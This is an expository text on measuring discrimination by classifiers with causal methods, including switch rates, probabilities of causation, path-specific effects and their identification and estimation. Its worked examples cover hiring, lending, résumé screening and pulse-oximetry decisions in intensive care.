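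The choice of operation matters less in some cases. Alvarez and Ruggieri also applied an invented admissions rule, based on grades and test scores, to the records of 21,790 law school applicants. For race, the counterfactual test flagged 256 non-white applicants and the ordinary test flagged 33. For sex, the counts were 78 and 77, presumably because the causal model gave sex little influence on grades and scores.

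### Paired résumés

A paired-résumé test changes a signal of race or sex and keeps the qualifications the same. In the best-known example, Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) answered job advertisements with fictitious résumés that were randomly given names such as Emily Walsh or Lakisha Washington. Employers called back applicants with white-sounding names substantially more often. Because the researchers assigned the names, this was an experiment and needed no causal model of how race affects a career. The same method works on a classifier.

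Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues (2026) automate the procedure in *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems*. Most of them work for the staffing company ManpowerGroup. They present their results as a worked example, not an audit of a deployed product. A language model writes résumés without any personal details, then makes nine versions of each by adding signals of sex, ethnic origin, age, place of residence, languages or disability. A second program ranks the résumés by how closely they match a job description, and the top ten form the shortlist.

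They tested 100 résumés for each of five jobs. Depending on the version, between 1.6% and 3.2% of candidates moved on or off the shortlist, within the 5% limit they had set. Of 90 checks on nine measures, 86 passed and four needed further investigation, including one on the neutral résumés.

The flip rates look less reassuring when split into NSR and PSR. Only a tenth of the candidates make the shortlist, so even a low overall flip rate can affect many of those shortlisted. The NSR was between about 8% and 16%, and the PSR between about 1% and 2%. In the worst versions, 8 of the 50 shortlisted candidates lost their places.

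These flips can't show which group the program favours, because it ranked each version only against other résumés of the same version. If it had taken the same number of points from everyone with a disability, the order would have stayed the same and nobody would have flipped. In a real competition, those candidates would have fallen behind candidates without a disability. Such a penalty would have lowered the average scores, but they rose very slightly in all nine versions, so there is no sign of one here.

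It is also hard to say what caused the flips. Every version changes at least two signals at once, so none isolates the effect of sex or disability. Some flips may have come from the new wording alone, because there is no control version that rewords the résumé without adding personal details, as Yang and colleagues' paraphrases did.

Even a flawless test of this kind covers only the causal paths from the signals on the résumé to the decision. Here those paths are limited, because another language model first reduces each résumé to a summary of skills, education and similar fields, which may omit the name. The test does not cover the path through a person's career, because it deliberately keeps the qualifications the same. Yashwant and colleagues say that counterfactual fairness "maps almost directly" onto their design, but that criterion would also require changing any experience that depends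 on sex.

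## Path-specific switch rates, and why averages do not determine them

The résumé test counts flips along one set of causal paths, those from the signals on a résumé to the decision. An auditor can count flips along any other set by using a path-specific prediction in the PSR and NSR. The resulting rates are harder to determine than path-specific effects, because an effect is the net change in a group's positive rate, and very different numbers of flips can produce the same net change.

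### Counting flips path by path

For people whose protected attribute has the value a, and a chosen set of paths π, the two rates are

PSR(π) = P(Ŷ(a' along π, a elsewhere) = 1 | A = a, Ŷ = 0)

NSR(π) = P(Ŷ(a' along π, a elsewhere) = 0 | A = a, Ŷ = 1)

These formulas combine published definitions and are not an established measure. The rates come from Pinto and colleagues, and the prediction comes from the literature on path-specific effects. Valério and colleagues recalculate all the other features after changing the attribute, so their PSR and NSR are the special case in which π contains every path.

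In the hiring example, the classifier rejects five of the six kinds of women. The table shows which of them it would accept if the attribute changed along each path.

| Background factor U | Direct path (sex entry only) | Indirect path (experience only) | Both paths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | no flip | no flip | no flip |
| 3 | no flip | no flip | flip |
| 4 | no flip | flip | flip |
| 5 | flip | flip | flip |
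| **Women's PSR** | **1/5** | **2/5** | **3/5** |

The woman with U = 6 gets the job in every case, so the women's NSR is always 0. Of the four accepted men, one would lose the job if only the sex entry changed (U = 3), two if only their experience changed (U = 3 and 4), and three if both changed (U = 3, 4 and 5). The men's NSR is therefore 1/4, 2/4 and 3/4, respectively.

Like the average effects, the direct and indirect switch rates add up to the total only by coincidence. Their sum can be less than the total. With the harsh employer, who rejects all women, the women's PSR is 1/6 along the direct path, 0 along the indirect path and 3/6 in total. The rates along separate paths can also sum to more than the total. For the two women who applied for physically demanding work, the PSR is 1/2 along the unfair paths, 1 along the fair path and 1 in total.

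The earlier identity relating the switch rates to the change in the positive rate still holds for each set of paths. Along the direct path, it gives 1/5 × 5/6 − 0 = 1/6, the women's natural direct effect.

### Necessity and sufficiency

Courts and epidemiologists ask similar questions about individual cases, such as whether a worker who fell ill after exposure to a chemical would have stayed well without it. Pearl defined two probabilities to answer such questions, and *Probabilities of Causation* (Tian and Pearl, 2000) works out what can be learned about them from data.

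- The probability of necessity covers people who had both the cause and the outcome. It is the share who would not have had the outcome without the cause.
- The probability of sufficiency covers people who had neither. It is the share who would have had the outcome if they had had the cause.

Within a group whose attribute is a, the NSR is the probability that a was necessary for a positive prediction, and the PSR is the probability that a' would have been sufficient for one. So the men's NSR of 3/4 is the probability that an accepted man needed to be a man to get the job. The women's PSR of 3/5 is the probability that being a man would have been enough to get a rejected woman the job.

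A rejected woman would more naturally ask whether she was rejected because she is a woman. If rejection is the outcome, the women's PSR is also the probability that being a woman was necessary for it. This connects the PSR to a legal rule of thumb. According to Tian and Pearl, courts have often accepted that an exposure caused an illness if it at least doubled the risk. When there is no confounding, the probability of necessity is at least 1 − 1/RR, where RR is the risk with the exposure divided by the risk without it, so causation is more likely than not if RR is greater than 2.

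In the hiring example, the probability of rejection is 5/6 for women and 2/6 for men, so RR is 2.5 and the probability of causation is at least 3/5. The rule is conservative because 1 − 1/RR is only a minimum, so an RR below 2 doesn't show that causation is unlikely.

### Direct and indirect parts of a flip

In *Mediation Analysis for Probabilities of Causation*, Kawakami and Tian (2024) split necessity and sufficiency into direct and indirect parts, so their measures are closely related to path-specific switch rates. They start with the people whose outcome would flip if everything changed. For a rejected woman, the flip counts as indirect if changing her experience alone would have flipped the outcome, and as direct otherwise.

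Every total flip falls into exactly one of these parts, so the parts always add up to the total. In the hiring example they are 1/5 and 2/5, the same as before, but the direct part now consists of a different woman, the one with U = 3, whom the classifier would still reject if only the sex entry changed. The woman with U = 5, for whom changing the sex entry alone is decisive, counts as indirect because extra experience would also have been enough. An auditor who wants to know who loses a job because of the extra point for men should therefore use PSR(π).

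For the same reason, the direct path can have an effect even when the direct part is zero. Kawakami and Tian reanalysed a randomised trial of job-search training for 899 unemployed people. They estimated that the training would relieve depression in 23.8% of them, and attributed all of this to greater confidence in looking for work. The original study had also found a direct effect. Kawakami and Tian explain that the two findings are compatible, because theirs means only that the gain in confidence would have been enough by itself to relieve the depression.

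*Mediated probabilities of causation* (Rubinstein, Cuellar and Malinsky, 2024) is motivated by the lawsuit that accused Harvard of discriminating against Asian American applicants. One theory in the case was that admissions officers gave these applicants lower personality ratings and then rejected them because of the ratings. For a rejected applicant with a poor rating, the probability of indirect causation is the chance that the applicant's race led to the rejection through the rating.

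Under strong assumptions, it is the product of two factors. Suppose Harvard rejected 90% of Asian American applicants with poor ratings and 60% of otherwise similar ones with good ratings. The first factor is 1 − 60/90 = 1/3. Suppose also that 60% of these applicants got poor ratings, but only 40% would have if the officers had not perceived them as Asian American. The other factor is 1 − 40/60 = 1/3, and the probability is 1/9. (These figures are invented, and Rubinstein and colleagues tested their method only on simulated data.)

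One assumption is that being perceived as Asian American never improved anyone's rating or chances. Another is that, among similar applicants, the ratings a person would get under each perceived race are unrelated to how the decision would respond to a rating. No experiment can guarantee this second assumption. But the factor for the ratings, 1/3, is an upper limit even under much weaker assumptions, because race can't have led to a rejection through the rating unless it lowered the rating.

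### What two averages leave open

Suppose a classifier gives a positive prediction to 40 people in a group of 100, and would give one to 50 of the same 100 under a'. Assume the auditor knows both figures exactly. Let c be the number of people who are positive in both cases. The other cells of the Counterfactual Confusion Matrix follow by subtraction.

| Cell | Number of people | If c = 40 | If c = 0 |
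|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent positive (CP) | c | 40 | 0 |
| Switched to negative (SN) | 40 − c | 0 | 40 |
| Switched to positive (SP) | 50 − c | 10 | 50 |
| Consistent negative (CN) | 10 + c | 50 | 10 |
| **PSR = SP / 60** | | **17%** | **83%** |
| **NSR = SN / 40** | | **0%** | **100%** |

No cell can be negative, so c can be anything from 0 to 40. The PSR can therefore be anywhere from 17% to 83%, and the NSR anywhere from 0% to 100%. Changing the attribute flips 10 of the 100 decisions at one extreme, all in the same direction, and 90 at the other. The average effect is 10 percentage points in both cases.

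In general, let p be the group's positive rate and q the rate it would have under a'. Then

max(0, q − p) / (1 − p) ≤ PSR ≤ min(q, 1 − p) / (1 − p)

max(0, p − q) / p ≤ NSR ≤ min(p, 1 − q) / p

Tian and Pearl derived these bounds by computing the smallest and largest values compatible with the data. The bounds are sharp, so narrowing them requires more data or stronger assumptions. Path-specific rates have the same bounds if q is the positive rate after changing the attribute along π only.

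In the hiring example, the women's acceptance rate is 1/6 and would be 4/6 if they had been men, so their PSR must lie between 3/5 and 4/5 and their NSR between 0 and 1. Both extremes can occur, under two equations for men's experience that produce identical data. The original equation, W = U + 2, gives the lowest values of both rates. The alternative considered earlier, W = 9 − U, reverses everyone's rank and gives the highest.

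Assuming monotonicity removes the uncertainty. Monotonicity here means that changing a to a' never turns a positive prediction into a negative one. The SN cell is then empty, so in the example with 100 people, the NSR is 0% and the PSR is exactly 17%. If monotonicity holds along each path separately, the average effects determine every path-specific rate.

Monotonicity is easier to defend for some paths than others. An auditor who can read the classifier's formula can see that the extra point never hurts a man. But the formula doesn't show whether some women would have had less experience as men, which might be true of women who made their careers in fields that favour women. Data can refute monotonicity but can't confirm it. If setting the attribute to a' would lower a group's positive rate, at least one person must lose a positive prediction. If the rate would rise, some people could still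 lose theirs, as long as more people gain one.

Even with monotonicity, the estimates need a lot of data to be precise. In a simulation by Kawakami and Tian, the true share of people whose outcome depended on the treatment was 7.4%. The 95% interval ran from 0% to 22.8% with samples of 100 people, and from 6.0% to 8.8% with samples of 10,000.

The averages can't reliably rank groups either. Mueller, Li and Pearl (2021), in *Causes of Effects*, imagine a vaccine that raises survival from 37% to 57% among older people and from 45% to 55% among younger people. The average effect is larger among older people, but the vaccine could save anywhere from 20% to 57% of them and from 10% to 55% of younger people. They say that records of who chose to take the vaccine could narrow these ranges to 20–40% and 40–55%, which would reverse the ranking. Likewise, the group with the larger average effect in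 an audit may have fewer flips.

### Narrowing the range

An auditor can often narrow the range by calculating it separately for different groups. Suppose half of the 100 people are under 40 and half are older, and the attribute does not affect age. Suppose also that the positive rate would rise from 70% to 90% among the younger people and stay at 10% among the older ones. The overall rates are still 40% and 50%.

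Among the 50 younger people, 15 have a negative prediction and 5 would have one under a', so between 10 and 15 switch to positive and at most 5 switch to negative. Among the 50 older people, at most 5 switch in each direction. In total, between 10 and 20 people switch to positive and at most 10 to negative, so the PSR is now between 17% and 33%, and the NSR between 0% and 25%.

Mueller and colleagues give a more dramatic example, in which a manufacturer credits its drug with the recovery of patients who chose to take it. If the patients are not split by sex, up to 29.7% of them could owe their recovery to the drug. But only 1 of the 110 women who took it recovered, so it can have cured few women. Of the 116 men who did not take it, 114 recovered, so very few men can have needed it to recover. Taking sex into account lowers the upper limit to below 2%.

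Accounting for mediators can also lower the upper limit. In another of their examples, a drug can affect recovery only by changing whether a patient develops inflammation. The inflammation rate is 10% with the drug and 10% without it, so the drug can change inflammation status in at most 20% of patients. The recovery rate is 50% both for patients with inflammation and for those without it. Taking inflammation into account lowers the largest possible share of patients cured by the drug from 50% to 10%. The same reasoning applies to a classifier that does not receive the protected attribute, because its decision can flip only for people whose other inputs would change with that attribute.

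These methods assume that the auditor has a suitable causal graph and the relevant data. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (Xie and Li, 2026) relaxes this requirement. Its method treats the probability of every combination of counterfactual outcomes as an unknown. Each available fact limits the unknowns, and an optimisation program finds the smallest and largest values that satisfy all the limits. For example, an auditor who knows the positive rates by age and by region, but not for each combination of the two, can use both sets of figures together. The method also allows attributes and outcomes with more than two values.

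### The probability of individual unfairness

The probability of individual unfairness, which Chikahara and colleagues try to keep low, counts flips in both directions:

P(Ŷ(0) ≠ Ŷ(1 along π, 0 elsewhere))

Here π is the set of unfair paths. For people with A = 0, this is a path-specific version of the overall switch rate and equals PSR(π) × P(Ŷ = 0) + NSR(π) × P(Ŷ = 1). For women in the hiring example, it is 1/6 along the direct path.

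For men, both predictions may be hypothetical, because the comparison starts from "woman" for everybody. The probability of individual unfairness along the direct path is also 1/6 for men, but it comes from the man with U = 5. As a woman, he would have had five years of experience, the level at which the extra point matters. The man with U = 3 is the one who would actually lose his job if the sex entry changed.

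Chikahara and colleagues can't calculate this probability from averages, so they use an upper bound. Let α be the probability that Ŷ(0) is positive, and β the probability that the path-specific prediction is positive. Then

P(Ŷ(0) ≠ Ŷ(1 along π, 0 elsewhere)) ≤ 2[α(1 − β) + β(1 − α)]

The expression in square brackets is the probability that the predictions would differ if they were statistically independent. The true probability is at most twice that. For the direct path in the hiring example, α is 1/6 and β is 2/6, so the upper bound is 78%. The sharp range is 1/6 to 1/2, and the true value is 1/6.

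The bound is valid, but it can be high even for a perfectly fair classifier. The earlier rule that accepts anyone with a background factor U of at least 4 ignores everything that sex affects, so no decision ever flips. But α and β are both 1/2, and the upper bound is 100%. The sharp range is also uninformative, since it runs from 0% to 100%.

The bound approaches zero only if α and β are both close to 0 or both close to 1, which means that the classifier rejects almost everyone or accepts almost everyone in the two situations the formula compares. Chikahara and colleagues use the bound as a penalty during training and describe the loss of accuracy as slight. On the Adult census records, their classifier was right 75.2% of the time, compared with 83.2% for an unconstrained one and 81.2% for Nabi and Shpitser's method, which limits only the average effect. Predicting a low income for everybody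 would be about as accurate as their classifier. On a German credit dataset, the figures were 75%, 81% and 78%, in the same order.

### Path-specific harm

Doctors and policymakers face the same problem when a treatment helps on average but harms some people. Yan, Frauen and colleagues (2026), in *Path-specific harm decomposition*, split this harm by causal path. Their framework concerns treatments, not classifiers, but the questions it asks have the same form. For a treatment (1 if given, 0 if not), a mediator M and an outcome Y for which higher is better, they define

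Direct harm = P(Y(1, M(0)) < Y(0, M(0)))

Indirect harm = P(Y(1, M(1)) < Y(1, M(0)))

Total harm = P(Y(1, M(1)) < Y(0, M(0)))

For a cancer drug, M might be its toxic side effects. Direct harm is the share of patients whom the drug would make worse off even if toxicity stayed at its level without the drug. Indirect harm is the share whom the change in toxicity makes worse off. Both are shares of the whole population, whereas the NSR is a share of the people who start with a positive prediction.

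The three shares need not add up. Yan and colleagues give an extreme example with two equally large groups.

| | Untreated, Y(0, M(0)) | Direct change only, Y(1, M(0)) | Fully treated, Y(1, M(1)) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the population | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| The other half | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The direct path harms the upper group and the indirect path harms the lower one, so each path harms half the population. But the treatment as a whole harms nobody, because everyone's final outcome is the same as their initial one. The average outcome is 1/2 in every column, so the average direct, indirect and total effects are all zero. If Y were a classifier's prediction, the total PSR and NSR would both be 0%, but both would be 100% along the direct path. Kawakami and Tian's measures would not reveal this, because they count only people whose outcome flips under the treatment as a whole.

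Yan and colleagues bound the harm by comparing the distributions of outcomes with and without the treatment. Suppose that 60% of similar patients would score below some threshold with the treatment, but only 40% would without it. At least 20% must then have become worse off. A gap in the opposite direction means some patients must have improved, which limits how many the treatment can have harmed. They find the threshold with the largest gap for each kind of patient, then average over all kinds. The published formula is for continuous outcomes, such as a classifier's score, so yes-or-no predictions require the four-cell calculation instead.

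In a simulation, all the average effects were positive but many people were worse off. The ranges in the table are calculated as if the outcome distributions were known exactly, so a larger sample would not narrow them.

| | Average effect | True share harmed | Range for the share harmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | +1.15 | 41.0% | 22.0% to 45.0% |
| Indirect | +0.07 | 22.3% | 17.7% to 79.7% |
| Total | +1.22 | 22.0% | 8.2% to 33.3% |

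Yan and colleagues also applied the method to Moving to Opportunity, a US experiment that randomly offered families vouchers to move to less poor neighbourhoods. Earlier studies had found that moving improved adults' mental health on average. Using neighbourhood poverty as the mediator, Yan and colleagues estimate that the offer directly harmed between 32% and 46% of adults. Allowing for sampling error lowers the minimum to 27%. The range for indirect harm, 4% to 94%, is too wide to be useful.

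The estimate for total harm is 34% to 48%, which implies that the offer made at least a third of adults worse off and at least half better off. It would be surprising if the families' characteristics before the experiment could separate the two groups so sharply. A simpler estimator gave a minimum of 13%, although it performed worse in the simulations. Any decline counts as harm, however small, so even an accurate figure would not show how many people were seriously harmed.

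### What queries to the classifier can settle

The direct path is an exception to this uncertainty, because an auditor who can run the classifier can enter a person's real record with only the sex changed. In the example of the physically demanding job, Chikahara and colleagues write the resulting prediction for a woman as h(1, Q, D(0), M(0)). D(0) and M(0) are her actual number of children and strength, so the auditor can calculate exactly whether her prediction flips without a causal model.

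Repeating this for everyone in the group fills all four cells of the matrix. In the hiring example, the average acceptance rates alone show only that the women's direct PSR is between 1/5 and 2/5 and their NSR is between 0% and 100%. Running the classifier on the six kinds of women with the sex entry changed gives a PSR of exactly 1/5 and an NSR of exactly 0%.

The result is exact only if the auditor supplies every input that the classifier uses and changes only the attribute. If the classifier makes random choices, the auditor must also keep them the same in both runs, or they may cause flips. Each person's comparison must start from their actual attribute. The probability of individual unfairness starts from "woman" for everybody, so for men it requires the experience they would have had as women, which the auditor cannot learn by querying the classifier.

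Other paths normally require a causal model, but queries can still settle some individual cases. Suppose another woman applies for the physically demanding job with a strength score of 3 and two children. The unfair paths are the direct one and the one through children, and the auditor doesn't know how many children she would have had as a man. Even with the extra point for men and no children, her total would be 4, below the required 5. The decision on her application therefore would not flip along the unfair paths, however many children she would have had. For the woman with a strength score of 4, a flip depends on whether she would have had no children as a man.

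## When the effects can be estimated from observational data

An auditor who can't run the classifier, or who wants to measure effects that pass through people's careers or incomes, usually has only observational data, which are records collected without an experiment. If certain assumptions hold, the average direct and indirect effects are identified, meaning that unlimited data of this kind would leave only one possible value for each.

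### Four assumptions

Consistency means that a person who actually has attribute a and mediator value w receives the prediction Ŷ(a, w). It fails if one recorded value covers different situations. For example, if a lender's table lists only total income but its classifier treats salaries and freelance earnings differently, an income of $50,000 doesn't correspond to a single prediction. Consistency also fails if the decision about one person depends on the other applicants, as when an employer shortlists the ten highest scores.

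The next assumption is no unmeasured confounding. The table must include every common cause of any two of the attribute, the mediator and the prediction. In the regional version of the hiring example, men have on average three more years of experience than women, two because of their sex and one because of their region. If the table omits region, the auditor will count all three years as an effect of sex and report an indirect part of 3/6 instead of 2/6.

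A hidden common cause of the mediator and the prediction must affect the prediction through an input that the table omits. For instance, illness may lower people's incomes and also make them miss payments. If the lender's classifier uses missed payments but the auditor's table doesn't list them, the auditor will attribute some of their effect to income. According to Plečko and Bareinboim, this kind of confounding prevents the auditor from separating direct from indirect effects, but the total and spurious effects remain identified. A hidden common cause of the attribute and the prediction, such as a region that the classifier uses but the table omits, leaves none of these effects identified.

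Overlap, also called positivity, means that the data contain the comparisons the calculation needs. The basic hiring example lacks overlap because some women have only one or two years of experience, while no man has fewer than three.

The last assumption is independence across counterfactual worlds. Among people with the same confounders, the mediator value someone would have under a must be unrelated to the prediction they would get under a' with any given mediator value. This assumption can fail even without ordinary confounding. Suppose half of all applicants are assertive, but the table doesn't record this. Assertive women have long careers and other women have short ones. Half of men have long careers, whether or not they are assertive. Interviewers hire a man only if he has a long career and is assertive, but ignore assertiveness in women.

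Assertiveness affects only careers among women and only hiring decisions among men, so there is no confounding within either group. If women were men but kept the careers they have as women, 1/2 of them would be hired, because every assertive woman has a long career. The estimate from the data is 1/4, because half of women have long careers and employers hire half of the men with long careers.

No experiment would reveal the mistake. If someone could assign sex and career length at random, half of the men with long careers would still get the job, so the estimate would again be 1/4. Such an experiment could expose ordinary confounding, though, and the table shows where overlap is missing. *Proximal Mediation Analysis with Hidden Recanting Witnesses* (2026) lists cross-world independence separately from the confounding and overlap assumptions, as the one that makes nested counterfactuals identifiable.

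Auditing an automated classifier is easier in this respect. If the classifier makes no random choices and the table includes all its inputs, those inputs determine its prediction. The prediction then can't share a hidden cause with the mediator or depend on how assertive someone is.

### The mediation formula

These assumptions let an auditor calculate a nested counterfactual, as in the following example of a hypothetical lender. The mediator is income, which is either low (W = 0) or high (W = 1), and there are no confounders.

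| | Share with high income | Approved, low income | Approved, high income | Approved overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women (A = 0) | 40% | 20% | 60% | 36% |
| Men (A = 1) | 70% | 30% | 80% | 65% |

The auditor wants to know how many women the lender would approve if it treated them as men but their incomes stayed the same.

1. Split the women by income: P(Ŷ(1, W(0)) = 1) = Σ P(Ŷ(1, w) = 1 and W(0) = w), where Σ adds the terms for w = 0 and w = 1.
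2. Use cross-world independence to separate the two events: Σ P(Ŷ(1, w) = 1) × P(W(0) = w).
3. Use consistency and the absence of confounding to replace the counterfactuals with recorded rates: Σ P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, W = w) × P(W = w | A = 0).

The last expression, the mediation formula, weights men's approval rate at each income level by the share of women at that level. Overlap guarantees that the table contains both quantities. Here the formula gives 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.50.

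The direct effect for women is therefore 50% − 36% = 14 percentage points. Changing their incomes as well would raise their approval rate from 50% to 65%, so the other 15 points of the gap are indirect.

With confounders, the auditor applies the formula separately to people with the same confounder values z and then averages the results:

P(Ŷ(a', W(a)) = 1 | A = g) = Σ P(Ŷ = 1 | a', w, z) × P(w | a, z) × P(z | g)

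The sum now runs over all values of w and z. Using the confounder values of group g gives the effect for that group, and using those of the whole population gives the effect for the population. Both results are averages, so they don't determine the switch rates, as explained earlier.

### The recanting witness

The formula can fail when the auditor wants to estimate the effect along only some of the indirect paths. Suppose an employer's classifier uses whether an applicant has taken a long career break (L) and whether they passed a skills test (M). Sex affects who takes a break, and a break makes people more likely to fail the test. The auditor accepts the test as relevant to the job but objects to penalising the break itself.

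```
A ──→ L ──→ M ──→ Ŷ
      │           ↑
      └───────────┘
```

To measure the unfair path A → L → Ŷ for a woman, the classifier has to receive the break she would have taken as a man, L(1), and the test result that follows from the break she took as a woman, M(L(0)). The calculation therefore needs both values of L for the same person. Researchers call L a recanting witness, by analogy with a witness who changes their testimony. This is the smallest graph in which the problem occurs.

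Suppose five of ten women have taken a break, and two of the ten would have taken one if they were men. Everyone who takes a break fails the test, and everyone else passes. The classifier rejects only people who took a break and failed the test, so it accepts five of the women. The effect of the unfair path depends on which two women would have taken a break if they were men.

| | Two of the five who took a break | Two of the other five |
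|---|---|---|
| Break as a man and failed test as a woman | 2 | 0 |
| Accepted after changing the unfair path only | 8 | 10 |
| Path-specific effect | 3/10 | 5/10 |

The auditor can't tell these cases apart, even with full knowledge of the classifier. The records show that half of women and a fifth of men take breaks, and an experiment that assigned sex at random would show the same. The total effect is 3/10 in both cases. If the auditor also assumes that being a man never causes anyone to take a break, the two women must be among the five, and the path-specific effect is 3/10.

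Avin, Shpitser and Pearl proved in 2005 that, when there are no hidden common causes and the background factors are independent, a path-specific effect is identified if and only if there is no recanting witness. *Graphical models for mediation analysis* (2018) explains that a recanting witness is a variable that the attribute affects directly and that lies on both a chosen path and an excluded path starting with the same arrow. An auditor can check for one by writing a or a' on each arrow that leaves the attribute. If any arrow needs both, the effect is not identified.

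Most of the decomposition can still be estimated. *On the magnitude, sign and ranking of recanting-twin path-specific effects* (2026) considers a fuller graph, in which the attribute also affects M and the outcome directly, and switches the four resulting paths one at a time. The data determine the direct effect, the effect through M alone and the combined effect of the two paths through L, but not how that combined effect divides between the two paths. The auditor in the example could therefore report the whole effect of career breaks, but not the part that bypasses the test.

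### Conditioning on a person's own record

The effect for people with a particular record can be unidentifiable even when the average effect for their group is identifiable. Wu and colleagues list this as a separate cause of unidentifiability. It can affect counterfactual fairness because that criterion conditions on all of a person's features.

In the lending example, the data show that 40% of women have a high income and that 70% would have one if they were men. They don't show which women would gain. Every woman with a high income might keep it, or as many as three quarters of them might lose it while all the women with low incomes gained a high one. The two extremes for 100 women are as follows.

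| | No woman would lose a high income | As many as possible would |
|---|---|---|
| Low-income women who would have a high income as men | 30 of 60 | 60 of 60 |
| High-income women who would keep it as men | 40 of 40 | 10 of 40 |
| Low-income women's approval rate as men | 55% | 80% |
| High-income women's approval rate as men | 80% | 42.5% |
| All women's approval rate as men | 65% | 65% |

The average is 65% in both columns, but a low-income woman can only learn that her own chances would be between 55% and 80%. The direct effect doesn't have this problem because it uses her actual income. If only her sex changed, her chance of approval would rise from 20% to 30%.

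Wu and colleagues compute such ranges by listing every way a variable could respond to its causes. Here there are four kinds of women: those who would have a high income either way, a low income either way, a high income only as a woman, or a high income only as a man. An optimisation program then finds the smallest and largest effects that any mix of these kinds could produce while fitting the data. In a simulation without hidden common causes, the true effect along one set of paths was 0.179. The program's range was 0.177 to 0.184, while an earlier method gave −0.261 to 0.266.

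Ranges for groups of people who share a particular record can be much wider, especially with hidden causes. In a simulation with a hidden common cause, Wu and colleagues calculated path-specific effects for four such groups. Each range was one unit wide and included zero, so they couldn't tell which value of the protected attribute the classifier favoured.

### A general test for nested counterfactuals

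In *Nested Counterfactual Identification from Arbitrary Surrogate Experiments*, Correa, Lee and Bareinboim (2021) developed a four-step test that covers all of these cases.

1. Remove the nesting by adding up the cases for each value of the inner variable, as in the first step of the mediation formula.
2. Add the other variables that influence those in the expression, and write each one as a response to its direct causes.
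3. Group the variables that share hidden causes. The probability of the whole expression is then the product of the groups' probabilities.
4. Check each group for contradictions, such as one variable responding to a while another responds to a'.

Correa and colleagues prove that a contradictory group is not identifiable from any combination of observational and experimental data. A group without contradictions corresponds to the result of some experiment, and their algorithm checks whether that result can be computed from the available data. If the algorithm fails, no other method can identify the effect without further assumptions.

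The test shows that several problems in counterfactual audits are the same problem, because each involves two versions of one variable for the same person. A recanting witness requires L(0) and L(1). Conditioning on a woman's income and then supposing that she had been a man requires W(0) and W(1), and a switch rate requires Ŷ(0) and Ŷ(1). In each case, the two versions share their background factors but respond to different values of the attribute.

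The test can also show that part of an audit is still possible. If region is unobserved and affects both sex and experience, the direct effect for women is still identified because it uses the experience that women actually have, but the indirect effect isn't, because it requires the experience that these women would have had as men. In the regional hiring example, an auditor who doesn't know about region would therefore still calculate the correct direct effect of 1/6, given enough overlap.

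### Three ways to calculate an identified effect

Real tables are finite and often have many columns, so the auditor can't read every rate from them. The most direct approach is a regression plug-in, in which the auditor fits one model of the prediction and another of the mediator, then puts their results into the mediation formula. Both models have to be right, but an auditor with access to the classifier can use it in place of the prediction model.

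Inverse weighting reweights the men so that their incomes match the women's, which avoids modelling the prediction. In the lending example, 60% of women but only 30% of men have low incomes, so each low-income man gets a weight of 0.6/0.3 = 2. Each high-income man gets a weight of 0.4/0.7, or about 0.57. Out of 100 men, the lender approves 9 with low incomes and 56 with high incomes. The weighted total is 9 × 2 + 56 × 0.57 = 50, or 50%, the same as before.

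The weights become unstable when overlap is poor. If only 1% of men had low incomes, each low-income man would have a weight of 60, and a decision about one of them could noticeably change the result.

A doubly robust estimator starts with the regression result and adds a weighted average of the regression's errors. Suppose the auditor's regression predicts that the lender approves 40% of low-income men, when the true rate is 30%. The plug-in result would be 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 56%. The regression is 10 points too high for the 30% of men with low incomes, who have a weight of 2, so the correction is −0.1 × 0.3 × 2 = −6 points, which brings the estimate back to 50%. If the regression were right and the weights wrong, the errors would average zero, and so would the correction.

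| Method | What has to be right |
|---|---|
| Regression plug-in | The models of the prediction and the mediator |
| Inverse weighting | The weights, and enough overlap to keep them stable |
| Doubly robust | Some of the models, though not all of them |

When there are confounders, the doubly robust method for nested counterfactuals models the attribute, the mediator and the prediction. Plečko and Bareinboim note that the method still works if one of these three models is wrong. They also describe double machine learning, which fits the models on one part of the data and calculates the effect on another, then swaps the parts. This lets the auditor use flexible machine-learning models. But a doubly robust estimator protects only against errors in these models. If region is a confounder and is missing from the table, all three estimation methods will converge on the same wrong indirect effect.

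### Selection into the data

The people in the table may also be a biased sample. Plečko and Bareinboim show that the formulas give the same numbers if inclusion depends only on the attribute and the confounders. The spurious part then measures the effect of selection, however, and not of a common cause.

Selection that depends on the mediator is more serious. Suppose that half of the low-income women in the lending example expect a rejection and never apply. Of every 100 women, 30 with low incomes and 40 with high incomes remain in the data. The lender approves 43% of them and, by the mediation formula, would approve 59% if it treated them as men. The direct part of the gap rises from 14 points to 16, and the indirect part falls from 15 to 6. The lender appears fairer because it has discouraged low-income women from applying. Every estimator gives this result because the women who never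 applied are not in the data.

Selection can also undermine benchmarks. Nabi and Shpitser tested their methods on the Adult census records, as did Chiappa and Gillam. *Selection, Ignorability and Challenges With Causal Fairness* (2022) finds that these data violate a condition that would guarantee identification of the path-specific effects in those tests. The published effects could still be right, but the usual argument for them does not apply.

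### A worked case from intensive care

Pulse oximeters, the fingertip clips that measure blood oxygen, tend to read too high for people with dark skin, so doctors may fail to notice that a patient needs more oxygen. In *Path-specific effects for pulse-oximetry guided decisions in critical care*, Zhang, Jung and colleagues (2025) estimated how much these errors affect the use of invasive ventilation, in which a machine breathes for the patient through a tube.

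The data were records of 37,222 intensive-care admissions from hospitals across the United States (the eICU database) and 4,897 from a hospital in Boston (MIMIC-IV). The attribute was race, with White patients as the baseline and Black patients as the comparison. The confounders were age, gender and measures of health before admission. One set of mediators, W, contained laboratory results and vital signs. The other, V, contained the oximeter reading, the more accurate oxygen level from an arterial blood sample, and the difference between them.

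The chosen path runs from race through the oxygen measurements to the ventilation decision. Its effect is

E[Y(1)] − E[Y(1, V(0, W(1)))]

where Y is the outcome, E is the average and 1 stands for "Black". The expression on the right keeps everything as it would be for a Black patient, except that the oxygen measurements respond as they would for a White patient with the same laboratory results and vital signs. W takes the value W(1) throughout, so it is not a recanting witness.

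Zhang and colleagues used a doubly robust estimator and rescaled its weights to average 1, which made the results more stable in simulations. A positive number means more or longer ventilation for Black patients.

| Effect through the oxygen measurements | eICU | MIMIC-IV |
|---|---|---|
| Share of patients ventilated (percentage points) | −0.21 (−0.23 to −0.19) | −0.46 (−0.56 to −0.36) |
| Length of first ventilation (hours) | 2.3 (2.2 to 2.5) | 7.4 (6.9 to 7.9) |

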